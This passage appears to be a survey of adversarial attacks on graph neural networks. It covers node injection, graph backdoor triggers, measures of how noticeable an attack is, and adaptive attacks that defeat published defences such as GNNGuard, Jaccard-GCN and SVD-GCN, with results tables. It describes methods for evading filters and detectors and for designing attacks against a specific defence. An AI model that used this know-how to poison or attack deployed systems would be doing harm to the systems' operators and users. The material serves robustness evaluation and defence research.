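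A realism constraint only takes options away from an attacker, so it would never increase the damage if the attacker could find the best attack on each model directly. HAO increases the damage to filtered models because the attacker is optimising against the wrong model, an undefended GCN, and the penalty partly makes up for the missing filter. HAO therefore resembles an adaptive attack by someone who knows that the defence compares features but doesn't know the exact defence. The results support this reading, since the gains are large against filters and small or negative elsewhere. HAO would still be a useful realism constraint if detectors that don't use homophily also classified the injected nodes as normal.

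### Other detectors, and CANA

In *Adversarial Camouflage for Node Injection Attack on Graphs*, Tao, Cao and colleagues (2022) tested G-NIA, an attack that trains a model to generate malicious nodes, on a network of Amazon products. Five standard anomaly detectors found 98% of the injected nodes on average, and still found 91% when the attack used HAO.

HAO made TDGIA's injected nodes more unusual. The average distance between an injected node's features and those of the most similar real product rose from 3.5 to 10.9, compared with 0.7 for real products. This is probably because HAO uses cosine similarity, which depends on the direction of a feature vector but not its length. An attacker can multiply all the features of an ordinary-looking node by ten without changing its homophily, which gives the node ten times the influence on its neighbours in a simple GCN layer. The experiment allowed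 feature values from −20 to 20, a range wide enough to allow such scaling.

Tao and colleagues propose a broader requirement, called camouflage, that the ego networks of injected nodes have the same distribution as those of normal nodes. A node's ego network consists of the node, its neighbours and their neighbours, along with the links and features. The attacker learns from the graph how similar neighbours usually are, so the requirement doesn't assume that linked nodes are alike.

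Their method, CANA, can be added to existing injection attacks. It trains a second model, the discriminator, to tell the ego networks of injected nodes from those of normal nodes. The attacker and the discriminator then train in alternation, with the attacker minimising

$$\mathcal L_{atk} + \alpha\,\mathcal L_{GAN} + \beta\,\mathcal L_{div}.$$

The first term rewards misclassified targets. The second is large when the discriminator recognises the injected nodes. The third discourages the attacker from making all the injected nodes alike, which would make them easier to detect as a group.

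The table shows the percentage of targets that a GNN misclassified on a network of Reddit posts, so higher numbers mean a stronger attack. The isolation forest and PCA (principal component analysis) are anomaly detectors that remove suspicious nodes before the GNN classifies the rest.

| Attack | GNNGuard | Isolation forest | PCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.59 | 9.15 | 9.25 |
| PGD | 24.79 | 11.44 | 14.94 |
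| PGD with HAO | 52.22 | 12.54 | 13.19 |
| PGD with CANA | 34.78 | 43.28 | 45.88 |
| TDGIA | 26.34 | 15.49 | 20.24 |
| TDGIA with HAO | 50.47 | 8.15 | 9.45 |
| TDGIA with CANA | 25.84 | 28.79 | 33.48 |

HAO helps attacks more than CANA does against GNNGuard, but it does little or nothing to get them past the anomaly detectors. TDGIA with HAO has practically no effect once the detectors have removed the suspicious nodes. CANA works much better against the detectors. With G-NIA as the underlying attack, CANA beats HAO against all three defences, so HAO isn't always the better choice even against a homophily defence. These results suggest that HAO hides nodes from one kind of check but doesn't make them unnoticeable in general.

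The comparison with anomaly detectors somewhat favours CANA, because the detectors analyse ego networks, which CANA learns to imitate. The attacks also inject 2,001 nodes into a network of 10,004. An administrator would probably notice that the network had grown by a fifth, however normal each new node looked.

Camouflage also reduces the damage an attack does. G-NIA alone makes the model misclassify up to 99% of its targets when there is no defence. Tao and colleagues suggest that an attacker first inject 1% of the nodes without camouflage, and use CANA for the rest only if these fail.

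### Starting from a copy of the target

Liu and colleagues try to avoid the trade-off with QUGIA, an attack that needs no surrogate model and no homophily penalty. The attacker queries the target model and sees how its predictions change. Each injected node starts as a copy of a victim node and links to that victim and some of its neighbours. The attack then changes a fixed number of features, switching each to the opposite end of its range, and keeps a new combination only if it makes the predictions worse. Over many queries, it learns which features are worth changing.

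The limit on changes keeps the injected node similar to the victim and usually to the victim's neighbours. If the victim is a paper with twenty words in its list and the attacker adds ten more to the copy, their cosine similarity is still 0.82.

In the Cora experiment with 5% extra nodes, QUGIA lowered the score of undefended models to 0.765 and defended ones to 0.742. The best attacks with HAO lowered them to 0.875 and 0.819. QUGIA therefore does more damage in both settings, but partly because it can use queries to test each change on the defended model itself, while the gradient-based attacks work on a surrogate (which had the same architecture as the target in these experiments). A defender might also detect QUGIA easily by searching for new papers that nearly duplicate existing ones.

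*Node Injection for Class-specific Network Poisoning* (Sharma, Kukreja and colleagues, 2023) uses imitation to influence how injected nodes are labelled. Its attack, NICKI, poisons the training graph so that a model assigns nodes of one class, such as fraudulent users, to another, such as legitimate users. An annotator, rather than the attacker, labels the injected nodes, so NICKI gives them the features and link patterns of legitimate users to make a legitimate label more likely. It also makes their internal vectors similar to those of the fraudulent users, so that a model trained on the graph will put both groups in the legitimate class. The imitation therefore has to convince the annotator as well as pass any filter.

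### From feature vectors to text

All these attacks optimise lists of numbers, but an attacker who wants to add a paper to a citation network has to write the paper. On Cora, it must contain the chosen words and no other words from the dataset's dictionary. In the arXiv network, a paper's features are averages of word embeddings (lists of numbers that represent the meanings of words) over its title and abstract. An attacker can change these averages only by choosing words, and there may be no readable abstract that produces the optimised values.

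*Intruding with Words* (2024) studies injection attacks in which the attacker injects text. Unnoticeability then also depends on whether the text makes sense, which anyone can judge by reading an injected abstract. A set of words could pass every test of homophily and still not form a sensible sentence. Having to write coherent text narrows the attacker's choice of features, so attacks on feature vectors may overestimate the damage a real attacker could do.

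### The same development in backdoor attacks

Backdoor attacks have gone through a similar sequence. The attacker attaches a small group of nodes, called the trigger, to some training nodes and gives those training nodes a chosen label. A GNN trained on this graph learns to associate the trigger with that label. The attacker can later get the same prediction for any other node by attaching a trigger to it, while the model behaves normally on nodes without one.

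*Unnoticeable Backdoor Attacks on Graph Neural Networks* (Dai, Lin and colleagues, 2023) tested three earlier backdoor attacks on the arXiv network. Its simplest defence deletes the 10% of links between the nodes with the lowest cosine similarity. A stricter version also discards the labels of the nodes they joined. The table shows the percentage of attempts that succeeded.

| Attack | No defence | Links deleted | Links and labels deleted |
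|---|---|---|---|
| SBA-Samp | 61.0 | 8.9 | 3.2 |
| SBA-Gen | 70.8 | 31.2 | 15.3 |
| GTA | 94.8 | 1.4 | 0.04 |

GTA is the most successful attack when no defence is used and the least successful when one is. It optimises its triggers for each node, while the two versions of SBA use triggers made by hand or at random. This optimisation probably makes the triggers less like the nodes they attach to, as it does with injected nodes. Dai and colleagues describe the defence's effect on accuracy as negligible. It lowered accuracy by at most about 1.5 points on the attacked graphs, but on a graph without an attack, deleting the links lowered accuracy from 65.5% to 62.2%.

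Their own attack, UGBA, requires every link in the trigger, and the link that attaches it to node $i$, to join similar nodes:

$$\min_{(u,v)\in E_B^i} \cos(x_u,x_v) \ge T.$$

Here $E_B^i$ is the set of these links, and $T$ is a fairly high threshold that depends on the dataset. HAO rewards a high average, so many similar nodes can offset one very dissimilar node, whereas this rule applies to the least similar link. UGBA also chooses which training nodes to poison, so that it needs fewer of them.

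The rule applies only to pairs of linked nodes, so a trigger made of several nearly identical nodes can satisfy it even if their features are unlike anything else in the graph, for example because all the values are far too large. Anomaly detectors exposed the same weakness in HAO. DPGBA, a backdoor attack from 2024, uses triggers meant to preserve the data distribution, much as CANA does for injected nodes.

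## How well noticeability measures detect attacks

Attack papers often cite unchanged degree or homophily distributions as evidence that an attack is hard to notice. In *On Measuring Unnoticeability of Graph Adversarial Attacks*, Jo, Hwang and colleagues tested how well comparing these distributions before and after an attack detects it. They found that an attacker who takes the comparison into account can pass it with almost no loss in attack performance, and they proposed a learned measure, HideNSeek, as a replacement.

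They tested four existing measures, each of which gives a higher number the more the attacked graph differs from the original. Two compare node degrees, one with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic and the other with Nettack's likelihood ratio. The other two also use the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, one to compare clustering coefficients and the other to compare node-centric homophily.

### Choosing the least noticeable edges

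The test attack works in three steps:

1. It runs an ordinary attack with four times the permitted budget. For a 4% attack on Cora, which allows 211 false links, this gives 844 candidates.
2. It calculates how much each candidate would raise the measure, and adds the one that raises it least.
3. It repeats the second step with the remaining candidates until it has spent the budget.

The ordinary attack here is PGD, which selects edges by following a gradient (Chen and colleagues use the same name for an injection attack). Every candidate comes from a search for damaging edges, so the attacker can pick candidates with low noticeability and still do harm.

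Jo and colleagues ran this attack on Cora with budgets from 4% to 20% of the edges. Compared with plain PGD, it lowered the noticeability scores by 64% to 100%, and by at least 97% for three of the four measures. The attack weakened by at most two percentage points of accuracy. For the clustering measure and the likelihood ratio, it became slightly stronger, which is possible because PGD doesn't find the best edges. A useful constraint would make the attacker give up some damage to lower the score, and none of these measures did.

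### Why a tenth of the edges can go unnoticed

In a second experiment, Jo and colleagues generated false links equal to 20% of Cora's edges and added them one at a time, starting with the least noticeable. The scores stayed close to zero until the added links equaled 5% to 12% of the original edges, depending on the measure. No measure reached statistical significance at the conventional 5% level before the attacker had added 528 false links, equal to 10% of the original edges.

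These measures summarise the whole graph, so they can miss severe damage to a small part. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic on degrees compares shares of nodes, so one paper in Cora can add at most 1/2,708 to it, however much that paper's degree changes. Suppose an attacker picks 96 papers and links each to 11 others in the group. This adds 528 false links, giving the average paper in the group almost three times as many false links as genuine ones. The other 2,612 papers keep their degrees, so the statistic is at most 96/2,708, or 0.035, and the test rejects only above about 0.037. The attacker could even link all 96 papers to one another, adding as many as 4,560 links, and still pass, although a local edge budget would rule this out.

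The 10% figure depends on the significance level. Nettack's threshold for the likelihood ratio is much stricter and would reject many attacks sooner, although an attacker can still evade it by offsetting one change in degree with another.

Some later attacks still rely on such comparisons. *Unveiling the Vulnerability of Graph-LLMs* (2025), which presents an attack on graphs whose nodes carry texts, supports its claim of structural stealth with degree and homophily distributions that hardly change, though it also checks the altered texts with human raters. *Devil's Hand* (2025), on poisoning attacks against privacy-preserving graph learning, concludes from similar homophily plots that its attack is "highly resistant to homophily-based defenses". Given the results on Cora, such plots are weak evidence because they don't show whether a defender could find the individual false links.

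### How HideNSeek works

HideNSeek first scores each link separately. Its learnable edge scorer, LEO, estimates how likely a link is to be genuine from three sources: a GNN run on the attacked graph, a second GNN run on a graph that LEO builds by linking nodes with similar internal vectors, and the similarity of the two nodes' features. LEO uses the second graph to reduce the influence of false links. It also learns how much weight to give each source for each pair of nodes.

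LEO has no known examples of false links to learn from. Its training treats every link in the attacked graph as genuine and an equal number of random unlinked pairs as non-links. After a 10% attack on Cora, 528 of the 5,806 links treated as genuine are false. Because most of the links are real citations, LEO mainly learns what ordinary citations look like. It gives low scores to links that don't fit this pattern, and each round of training leaves out the lowest-scoring ones. The method needs no knowledge of the attack, but it relies on false links looking more like random pairs than like citations.

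HideNSeek then turns the scores into a single number, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). For this step the researcher needs the original graph, to know which links are false. Take four genuine links and two false ones:

| LEO score | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Link | genuine | genuine | genuine | false | genuine | false |

Going from the highest score to the lowest, the curve rises by 1/4 for each genuine link and moves right by 1/2 for each false one. It climbs to 0.75, moves right, climbs to 1 and moves right again. The area below it is

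$$\tfrac12 \times 0.75 + \tfrac12 \times 1 = 0.875.$$

This is also the chance that a random genuine link scores higher than a random false one, which is true of seven of the eight possible pairs. The higher the AUROC, the more noticeable the attack. (The rates printed in the paper's appendix divide by the number of links visited so far, which would not give this curve. The main text describes the standard calculation.)

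The AUROC does not shrink when false links are rare. If the example had a hundred copies of each genuine link, it would have 400 genuine links and two false ones, and the AUROC would still be 0.875. A test that compared the distribution of all scores with and without the false links would find almost no difference, because only two of the 402 links are false.

### How well LEO finds false links

Jo and colleagues compared LEO with eleven other ways of scoring links, on six graphs under five attacks that each changed 10% of the edges. LEO had the highest AUROC in 23 of the 28 combinations of graph and attack they could run. The table shows some of the results for Cora. DICE adds random links between classes and deletes random links within them. The last two scorers in the table are simple models that judge each link by the degrees or the homophily of its two nodes.

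| Scorer | Random links | DICE | PGD | Structack | Metattack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEO | 0.894 | 0.899 | 0.874 | 0.941 | 0.894 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.802 | 0.809 | 0.809 | 0.842 | 0.840 |
| Degree model | 0.672 | 0.663 | 0.738 | 0.880 | 0.549 |
| Homophily model | 0.639 | 0.645 | 0.731 | 0.730 | 0.682 |

LEO's advantage over cosine similarity is much larger on Chameleon and Squirrel, two networks of Wikipedia pages where fewer than a quarter of the links join pages of the same class. Cosine similarity performs close to chance there, with AUROCs between 0.45 and 0.59, while LEO gets at least 0.88. A learned scorer can therefore find false links on graphs with little of the similarity between linked nodes that a homophily defence relies on.

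Three of the five cases in which another model outscored LEO involved PGD attacks. On Chameleon, the degree model scored 0.943 and LEO scored 0.880. On Squirrel, a model based on clustering coefficients scored 0.955 and LEO scored 0.926. Degrees and clustering can therefore reveal false links very well when the defender examines links one at a time. The older measures lose much of this information because they reduce the whole graph to one distribution.

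The same approach works for changed features. Jo and colleagues trained a similar scorer to find altered words and compared it with Nettack's co-occurrence test. On Cora, after Metattack altered 4% of the features, the learned scorer had an AUROC of 0.94 and the co-occurrence test had 0.72. Against RWCS, another feature attack, the AUROCs were 0.77 and 0.52, so the co-occurrence test was barely better than guessing.

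A scorer with a high AUROC can still raise many false alarms. One about as good as LEO on Cora might flag 80% of the false links and 20% of the genuine ones. After a 2% attack, it would flag 85 of the 106 false links and 1,056 genuine ones. *VAE-Inf* (2026), a paper on classification with rare classes, warns that AUROC can mislead in such cases and recommends the area under the precision–recall curve, which reflects how many of the flagged items are correct. However, *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (McDermott, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) shows that this measure is not better in general. AUROC suits HideNSeek's purpose of comparing attacks of different sizes, but a defender who plans to delete links also needs to know the number of false alarms.

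Deleting the lowest-scoring links seems worthwhile. After 10% attacks, Jo and colleagues removed the same number of links with LEO and with four other filters, including those from Jaccard-GCN and GNNGuard, and trained several GNNs on the resulting graphs. LEO improved the accuracy of all of them. With MedianGCN, which takes medians over neighbours instead of averages, accuracy was up to 12.4% better than with the next best filter.

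### Is HideNSeek harder to bypass?

To compare how easily an attacker can bypass each measure, Jo and colleagues generated a 10% attack with PGD and added its links in two different orders, one random and one that kept the measure as low as possible. They plotted the noticeability score against the GNN's accuracy for both orders and calculated

$$\text{bypass rate} = 1 - \frac{\text{area under the adaptive curve}}{\text{area under the original curve}}.$$

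HideNSeek had the lowest bypass rate on every graph. The paper describes it as 0.38 to 5.75 times "less bypassable" than the next best, which seems to mean that the next best measure's bypass rate was 1.4 to 6.8 times as high.

This comparison favours HideNSeek because the measures have different scales. The older measures are near zero when they detect nothing, but HideNSeek is an AUROC, which is about 0.5 in that case. An attacker who lowered its value from 0.874 to 0.5 would make it useless, but the reduction would be only 43%. A scorer that ranked links at random would give about 0.5 for an attack of any size, so it would look both hard to bypass and sensitive to small attacks. LEO's detection results show that it does much better than random, but the bypass rates exaggerate HideNSeek's lead. Subtracting 0.5 from HideNSeek's values before calculating the reductions would give a fairer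 comparison.

The attacker in this test is also weak. Both orders end with the same 528 links on Cora, so the attacker can only choose which come first. On Cora, Jo and colleagues also let the attacker select from a larger pool, as in their first experiment, and HideNSeek's score fell less than those of the older measures. But PGD had generated that pool without taking HideNSeek into account. A more capable attacker would search from the start for harmful links that LEO rates as plausible. Research on image classification gives reason for caution. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) bypassed ten detection methods and concluded that properties believed to be intrinsic to adversarial images were not intrinsic.

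Tests of similar edge scorers suggest that knowing the scorer helps an attacker avoid detection, but that avoiding detection makes the attack less successful. *EDoG* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2022) combines link prediction with a model of ordinary subgraphs and a search for outliers. In its tests, the adaptive attacker ran this detector first and chose only from the least suspicious quarter of the possible links. On Cora, the success rate of attacks with a single false link fell from 47.5% to 7.0%, and in most other settings success fell by more than half. The restriction may have been stricter than necessary, since some links outside that quarter might also have escaped detection.

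Lee and Park (2025), in *Self-supervised Adversarial Purification for Graph Neural Networks*, went further and gave the attacker full knowledge of both the scorer and the classifier. Their scorer, GPR-GAE, learns to separate genuine links from randomly added ones, then adjusts the weights of all links over several rounds before a GNN classifies the nodes. The table shows a GCN's percentage accuracy on Cora, with budgets relative to the links of the attacked nodes.

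| Attack | GCN | GCN with GPR-GAE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.4 | 79.4 |
| 25%, global budget only | 46.9 | 69.7 |
| 25%, with local limits | 51.2 | 74.1 |
| 50%, global budget only | 29.3 | 61.3 |
| 50%, with local limits | 40.5 | 72.5 |

The attacker still lowers accuracy by 18 points at the largest budget, but by far less than without the scorer.

*Let Prompts Bridge Defense Knowledge* (Xue, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces ProGAP, a defence that resembles LEO more closely because it combines a GCN's score for each link with the cosine similarity of the nodes' features. Under an adaptive poisoning attack on Cora, ProGAP kept 72.1% accuracy, compared with 59.7% for a plain GCN, though a better search for attacks could still lower the 72.1%. Under Metattack with 25% of the edges changed, removing the GCN's score lowered accuracy from 77.4% to 62.8%, and removing the similarity instead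 lowered it to 65.7%.

An attacker may not need to know the defender's scorer. The attack in *Blackknife* trains its own classifier to recognise altered neighbourhoods and chooses changes that this classifier misses. When the defender used a separately trained detector, the attack's success rate on a network of research authors fell from 69% to 51%, while that of a competing attack without this training fell from 59% to 6%. Learning to evade one detector therefore helped against another, though it did not make the attack undetectable.

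### Noticeable does not mean harmful

HideNSeek doesn't measure whether an attack changes predictions or correct labels. On Cora, random links and Metattack's links both have an AUROC of 0.894, although Metattack chooses its links to cause damage. HideNSeek also doesn't measure how many false links an attack adds, so one link and a thousand can have the same AUROC if they rank equally low. It can't rate an attack that only deletes links, because such an attack adds no false links to rank.

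Conversely, LEO may give a high score to a false link that changes a paper's correct label if the two papers it joins share much of their vocabulary. Jo and colleagues note that Gosch and colleagues measured such changes directly, but only on synthetic graphs where the best possible classifier is known. HideNSeek therefore addresses only detection, so researchers still need an edge budget and a separate check that the correct labels have not changed.

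### A learned measure or a learned defence?

HideNSeek uses LEO's scores to rate an attack, and a defender can use the same scores to delete links. This partly answers Zheng and colleagues' objection that comparisons with the original graph are useless to a defender who doesn't have it. The defender can't compute the AUROC without the original graph, but can still run LEO to find suspicious links.

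It also means that HideNSeek measures how well one defence, LEO, would find the false links. A high value is good evidence that an attack is noticeable, because LEO has separated most of the false links from the genuine ones, but a low value shows only that LEO failed to do so. Judging attacks by their success against LEO would repeat the problem with HAO, where the defences under test also determined whether an attack was unnoticeable.

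Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved a more general connection between detection and defence. Suppose a detector accepts clean graphs and rejects every graph that differs from a clean one by up to ten edges and causes a wrong prediction. Given a graph with at most five changed edges, we could search all graphs within five edges of it until the detector accepts one. The search must succeed, because the clean graph is among them. The accepted graph is within ten edges of the clean one, so the detector would have rejected it if it caused a wrong prediction. Classifying the accepted graph therefore gives the right answer. The search is far too slow to use, but a perfectly reliable detector for ten changes would still imply a robust classifier for five. Tramèr applied this reasoning to 14 published detectors and found that the claims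 for 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any known. LEO has no such guarantee, and its AUROC is an average over links from particular attacks, so its good results don't imply a robust classifier.

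## Attacks designed against a specific defence

Researchers who propose a defence usually test it with transfer attacks computed on an undefended GCN. Mujkanovic and colleagues retested seven defences with adaptive attacks designed for each one. On average, measured robustness fell by 40%.

### What a transfer attack leaves untested

In the earlier example, an attacker links paper $v$ to a theory paper with a score of −2. Suppose this theory paper shares no words with $v$, and a second one has a score of −1.9 and shares one word with $v$. On an undefended GCN, the first link lowers the sum for $v$ to −0.21 and the second lowers it to −0.17, so either one changes the prediction. An attack computed on the GCN picks the first. Jaccard-GCN deletes links between papers with no words in common, including this one, so $v$ counts as protected in the test. An attacker who knows about the filter picks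 the second link, which the filter keeps.

The test covered only the edge that the surrogate ranked highest. The ranking was nearly a tie, and because the surrogate had no filter, its ranking didn't account for whether an edge would survive one.

According to Mujkanovic and colleagues, most tests of defences take their false edges from Nettack or Metattack, which both use a simplified GCN as the surrogate. Papers that use PGD, the gradient attack on edges, have almost always run it on a GCN too. The exceptions among the defences the group studied were SVD-GCN and Soft-Median-GDC, whose designers had attacked their own models. The new attacks lowered the robustness of both further.

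### How to construct an adaptive attack

The method has six steps:

1. Work out how the defence operates. A filter that runs once before training needs a different attack from one that reweights edges in every layer.
2. Look for obvious weaknesses with attacks that need no gradients. One of these, greedy brute force, tries every edge change at the target or its direct neighbours, keeps the one that hurts the defended model most, and repeats.
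3. Run a gradient attack on the defended model itself. A cheap attack that computes the gradient only once is useful for trying out ideas, and PGD can then replace it.
4. Repair the gradients where the defence disrupts them. A filter with a hard threshold, for example, can leave the attacker with no gradient for the edges it removes. The attacker can replace it with a smooth approximation, or switch it off during the search and switch it on again for the final test.
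5. Choose a loss that matches the goal of changing as many predictions as possible.
6. Tune the attack, for instance its step size and number of steps.

The fifth step matters because cross-entropy, the usual training loss, keeps growing as a wrong prediction gets worse. The table compares two changes in the probability of the correct class in a two-class problem. The first affects a node the model already misclassifies, and the second turns a correct prediction into a wrong one.

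| Attack loss | From 0.10 to 0.01 | From 0.55 to 0.45 |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | +2.30 | +0.20 |
| Probability margin | +0.18 | +0.20 |
| Tanh of the logit margin | +0.02 | +0.40 |

An attacker who maximises cross-entropy would use the budget on the first node and gain nothing. The probability margin is the highest probability of a wrong class minus that of the correct class. The last loss computes the same difference from the model's raw scores and flattens it at both ends, so nodes near the decision boundary count most. The two margin losses gave the strongest global attacks in almost all cases.

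Small details of an attack can also change how robust a defence appears. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) compared implementations of attacks on image classifiers, scoring each by how close it came to the best result of any attack they had. One library's implementation of the APGD attack scored 90.9%, while another's scored 26%.

Poisoning is harder, because the model trains again on the altered graph. Mujkanovic and colleagues either reuse the false edges from an evasion attack or compute gradients through the whole training run, as Metattack does. Metattack flips one edge at a time and keeps each flip, so they also wrote Meta-PGD, which can revise earlier choices. Pro-GNN was particularly difficult to poison because false edges that worked against one trained copy often failed when the model trained again from a different random seed. Mujkanovic and colleagues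 solved this by computing the attack on several copies with different seeds and choosing one at random for each step.

### Attacking three defences

A first working attack on Jaccard-GCN took about half an hour. The filter drops edges before training, and a dropped edge has a gradient of zero, so a gradient attack avoids such edges without modification. Nettack needs only one change, which is to consider only edges that the filter keeps. The filter constrained the attacker very little, since the pairs of papers that the strongest global attacks linked or unlinked had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.037, compared with 0.028 for attacks on a GCN.

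To attack GNNGuard, the attacker has to keep the cosine threshold from suppressing the gradients of candidate edges and increase a small constant that prevents division by nearly zero. Mujkanovic and colleagues followed the released code, which differs from the published formulas. The code removes edges with a cosine below 0.1, omits the learned pruning, and applies an exponential to each neighbour's share of the total similarity, which makes the weights much more equal. For the three neighbours in the earlier example, with cosines of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the published formula gives the first neighbour six times the weight of the third, while the code gives it only $e^{0.6}/e^{0.1} \approx 1.65$ times the weight, before a final normalisation. A false neighbour that passes the threshold therefore keeps much of its influence.

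Edge deletions also made up a larger share of the changes in the strongest attacks on GNNGuard than in those on a GCN. The share was 13.9% compared with 2.3% in attacks on single nodes, and 1.2% compared with 0.1% in global attacks. This makes sense because GNNGuard can't restore genuine edges, so deletions become relatively more useful once it has blocked the most harmful additions. Deleting a genuine edge also gives the remaining neighbours more weight. If the attacker in the example deletes the edge to the most similar neighbour, the least similar one's share of the total weight (again before the final normalisation) rises from 20% to 27%.

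SVD-GCN took three days. Its low-rank approximation of the adjacency matrix, here of rank 50, keeps the main pattern of links and discards much of the detail. Nettack wastes its budget on edges that this approximation erases, and the approximation's own gradients are too unstable to follow. Mujkanovic and colleagues therefore estimated how much of each possible edge would survive. If $v_1,\dots,v_{50}$ are the vectors that span the approximation, the weight of an edge between nodes $i$ and $j$ is

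$$W_{ij} = \frac{P_{ii}+P_{jj}}{2}, \qquad P = \sum_{k=1}^{50} v_k v_k^{\top}.$$

The value $P_{ii}$ lies between 0 and 1 and measures how much of a change to node $i$'s links the approximation preserves. These values sum to 50 across the citation network's 2,485 nodes, an average of 0.02, so the approximation nearly erases a typical false edge. But some well-connected nodes have much higher values, and the attacker concentrates on them by multiplying each candidate's gradient by $W_{ij}$. The nodes in these attacks had an average degree of 19.9, compared with about 2 in global attacks on a GCN.

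Changing only 2% of the edges reduced SVD-GCN's accuracy to below 24%. The same kind of defence had looked strong against Zhu and colleagues' transfer attacks. SVD-GCN's low-rank approximation of the graph removes the edges that Nettack usually adds, but it makes the model far more sensitive to changes at well-connected nodes.

### The experiment

Mujkanovic and colleagues sorted 49 published defences into categories and chose seven to represent them. Jaccard-GCN, SVD-GCN and Pro-GNN change the graph. GRAND changes the training by using many copies of the data with some nodes' features removed. The other three change the architecture. GNNGuard reweights edges, RGCN represents each node by a mean and a variance and reduces the influence of uncertain values, and Soft-Median-GDC replaces the average over neighbours with an approximate median.

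They used two citation networks, Cora ML and CiteSeer, and split the nodes of each at random five times into 10% training, 10% validation and 80% test. Their Cora ML has 2,485 papers, 5,069 edges and 1,433 words, so it appears to be the largest connected part of Cora rather than the 2,810-paper network that Gosch and colleagues used. Global attacks could change up to 15% of the edges. Local attacks targeted 120 nodes per split, 20 from each of six degree groups, and for each target could change up to twice as many edges as it had. They ran both kinds of attack as evasion and as poisoning.

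For each budget, they kept the most damaging attack, even if it was designed for another defence. They also tuned every model, including the GCN, to be as robust as possible without losing accuracy on the clean graph. Tuning the GCN makes the comparison fairer, because most of the defences are modified GCNs and could otherwise beat it just by having better settings.

### The relative area under the curve

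Accuracy at a single budget can be misleading, because a defence may do well at 5% and badly at 10%. Mujkanovic and colleagues plot accuracy against the budget and summarise the curve by the area below it. With global attacks, accuracy keeps falling as the budget grows, so they needed a place to stop. They stop where the curve meets the accuracy of an MLP, since beyond that point the defender would do better to discard the graph. The relative area under the curve (RAUC) is

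$$\text{RAUC} = \int_0^{b_0} \big(c(b) - a_{MLP}\big)\,db,$$

where $c(b)$ is the accuracy at budget $b$, $a_{MLP}$ is the accuracy of the MLP, and $b_0$ is the budget at which the two are equal. They then rescale the result so that an MLP scores 0 and a model with 100% accuracy at every budget scores 1.

Suppose that the MLP gets 65% and the largest budget is 15%. Model A starts at 85% and loses two points for every 1% of edges changed, so it meets the MLP at a budget of 10%. Model B starts at 80% and loses one point for every 1%, so it meets the MLP at 15%. The areas are triangles:

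$$\text{A: } \frac{20 \times 10}{2} = 100, \qquad \text{B: } \frac{15\times 15}{2} = 112.5.$$

A perfect model would have an area of $35 \times 15 = 525$, so A scores 0.19 and B scores 0.21. B has the higher score although A is more accurate at every budget below 5%. Someone who expects only small attacks should therefore look at the curves as well.

For local attacks they use the ordinary area under the curve, because the attacks eventually change the prediction for nearly every target.

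### Results

The table compares each model's RAUC on Cora ML under global attacks designed for the tuned GCN and under those designed for the model itself.

| Model | Poisoning, made for GCN | Poisoning, made for model | Evasion, made for GCN | Evasion, made for model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Jaccard-GCN | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| GNNGuard | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.39 | 0.15 |
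| SVD-GCN | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| Pro-GNN | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| RGCN | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| GRAND | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.23 |
| Soft-Median-GDC | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 0.29 |

Every defence looks better than the GCN under transfer attacks. GNNGuard's evasion score is nearly double the GCN's, but it drops by 62%, to well below the GCN's, when the attack takes GNNGuard into account. Jaccard-GCN's score drops by 42%, also to below the GCN's. Under poisoning, GNNGuard and Jaccard-GCN both end at 0.10, but an attack designed for Pro-GNN also brings the GCN down to 0.10, so the poisoning comparison is best treated as a tie.

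The 40% figure is the average of such scores across all the defences and settings, not a drop in accuracy of 40 percentage points. Under global attacks, almost half of the defences did worse than the tuned GCN, and most of the rest were about as robust as it was.

Some defences still improved robustness. Soft-Median-GDC scores 0.29 against evasion on Cora ML, and GRAND did comparatively well on CiteSeer. This may be partly because neither depends on a fixed similarity threshold that an attacker can stay just above, but RGCN has no such threshold either and gained almost nothing. The defences also ranked differently on the two networks. Researchers develop most defences on these two networks, so results on others could be worse.

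Mujkanovic and colleagues argue that their comparison of defences with a GCN more likely favours the defences, because many researchers have spent years improving attacks on GCNs, while there has been only one serious attempt to attack each defence. If so, later attacks would lower the defences' scores more than the GCN's. This argument responds to the objection that the adaptive attacks are simply better attacks, and that equal effort would lower a GCN's score just as much.

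They also tested a larger graph, the arXiv network, which has about 169,000 papers. Its features are continuous, so they replaced the Jaccard similarity in the filter with cosine similarity. The filter helped a little against a transfer attack, but under an adaptive attack the filtered model did slightly worse than a plain GCN. This experiment used a single random seed.

### Reusing the attacked graphs

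Designing a new attack for every defence takes time, so Mujkanovic and colleagues published their altered graphs as a "robustness unit test". Anyone can run a new defence on them, and if even one graph removes the defence's advantage, the defence is not robust in the worst case. *GPromptShield* (2026), which proposes a defence for GNNs adapted to new tasks through learned prompts, uses the collection this way. It reports that the collection contains about 2,700 graphs, with attack budgets from 0% to 15%.

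A defence can pass the test and still be weak, as SVD-GCN shows when the attack designed for it is left out. The most damaging evasion attack designed for any other model leaves SVD-GCN with an RAUC of 0.25, better than the GCN's 0.21, but the attack designed for SVD-GCN leaves it with 0.02. In 15 of 16 cases, the attack designed for a model did at least as much damage as any attack designed for another model. The collection is useful for rejecting a defence quickly, but a good result on it can't replace an adaptive attack.

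### An edge budget or a homophily constraint?

These experiments limit the attacker only by an edge budget. Mujkanovic and colleagues considered adding Nettack's degree test but rejected it because the degree distribution is one arbitrary property among many, it describes the whole graph and has no clear relationship to the class of a single node, and Metattack had already satisfied the test with almost no loss of effectiveness. They conclude that enforcing the test would amount to adding an extra, weak defence.

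Chen and colleagues take nearly the opposite view of homophily. They argue that an injection attack that ignores homophily is useless for evaluating robustness, because even a fragile model can stop it by deleting the links that look out of place. They propose HAO to address this problem.

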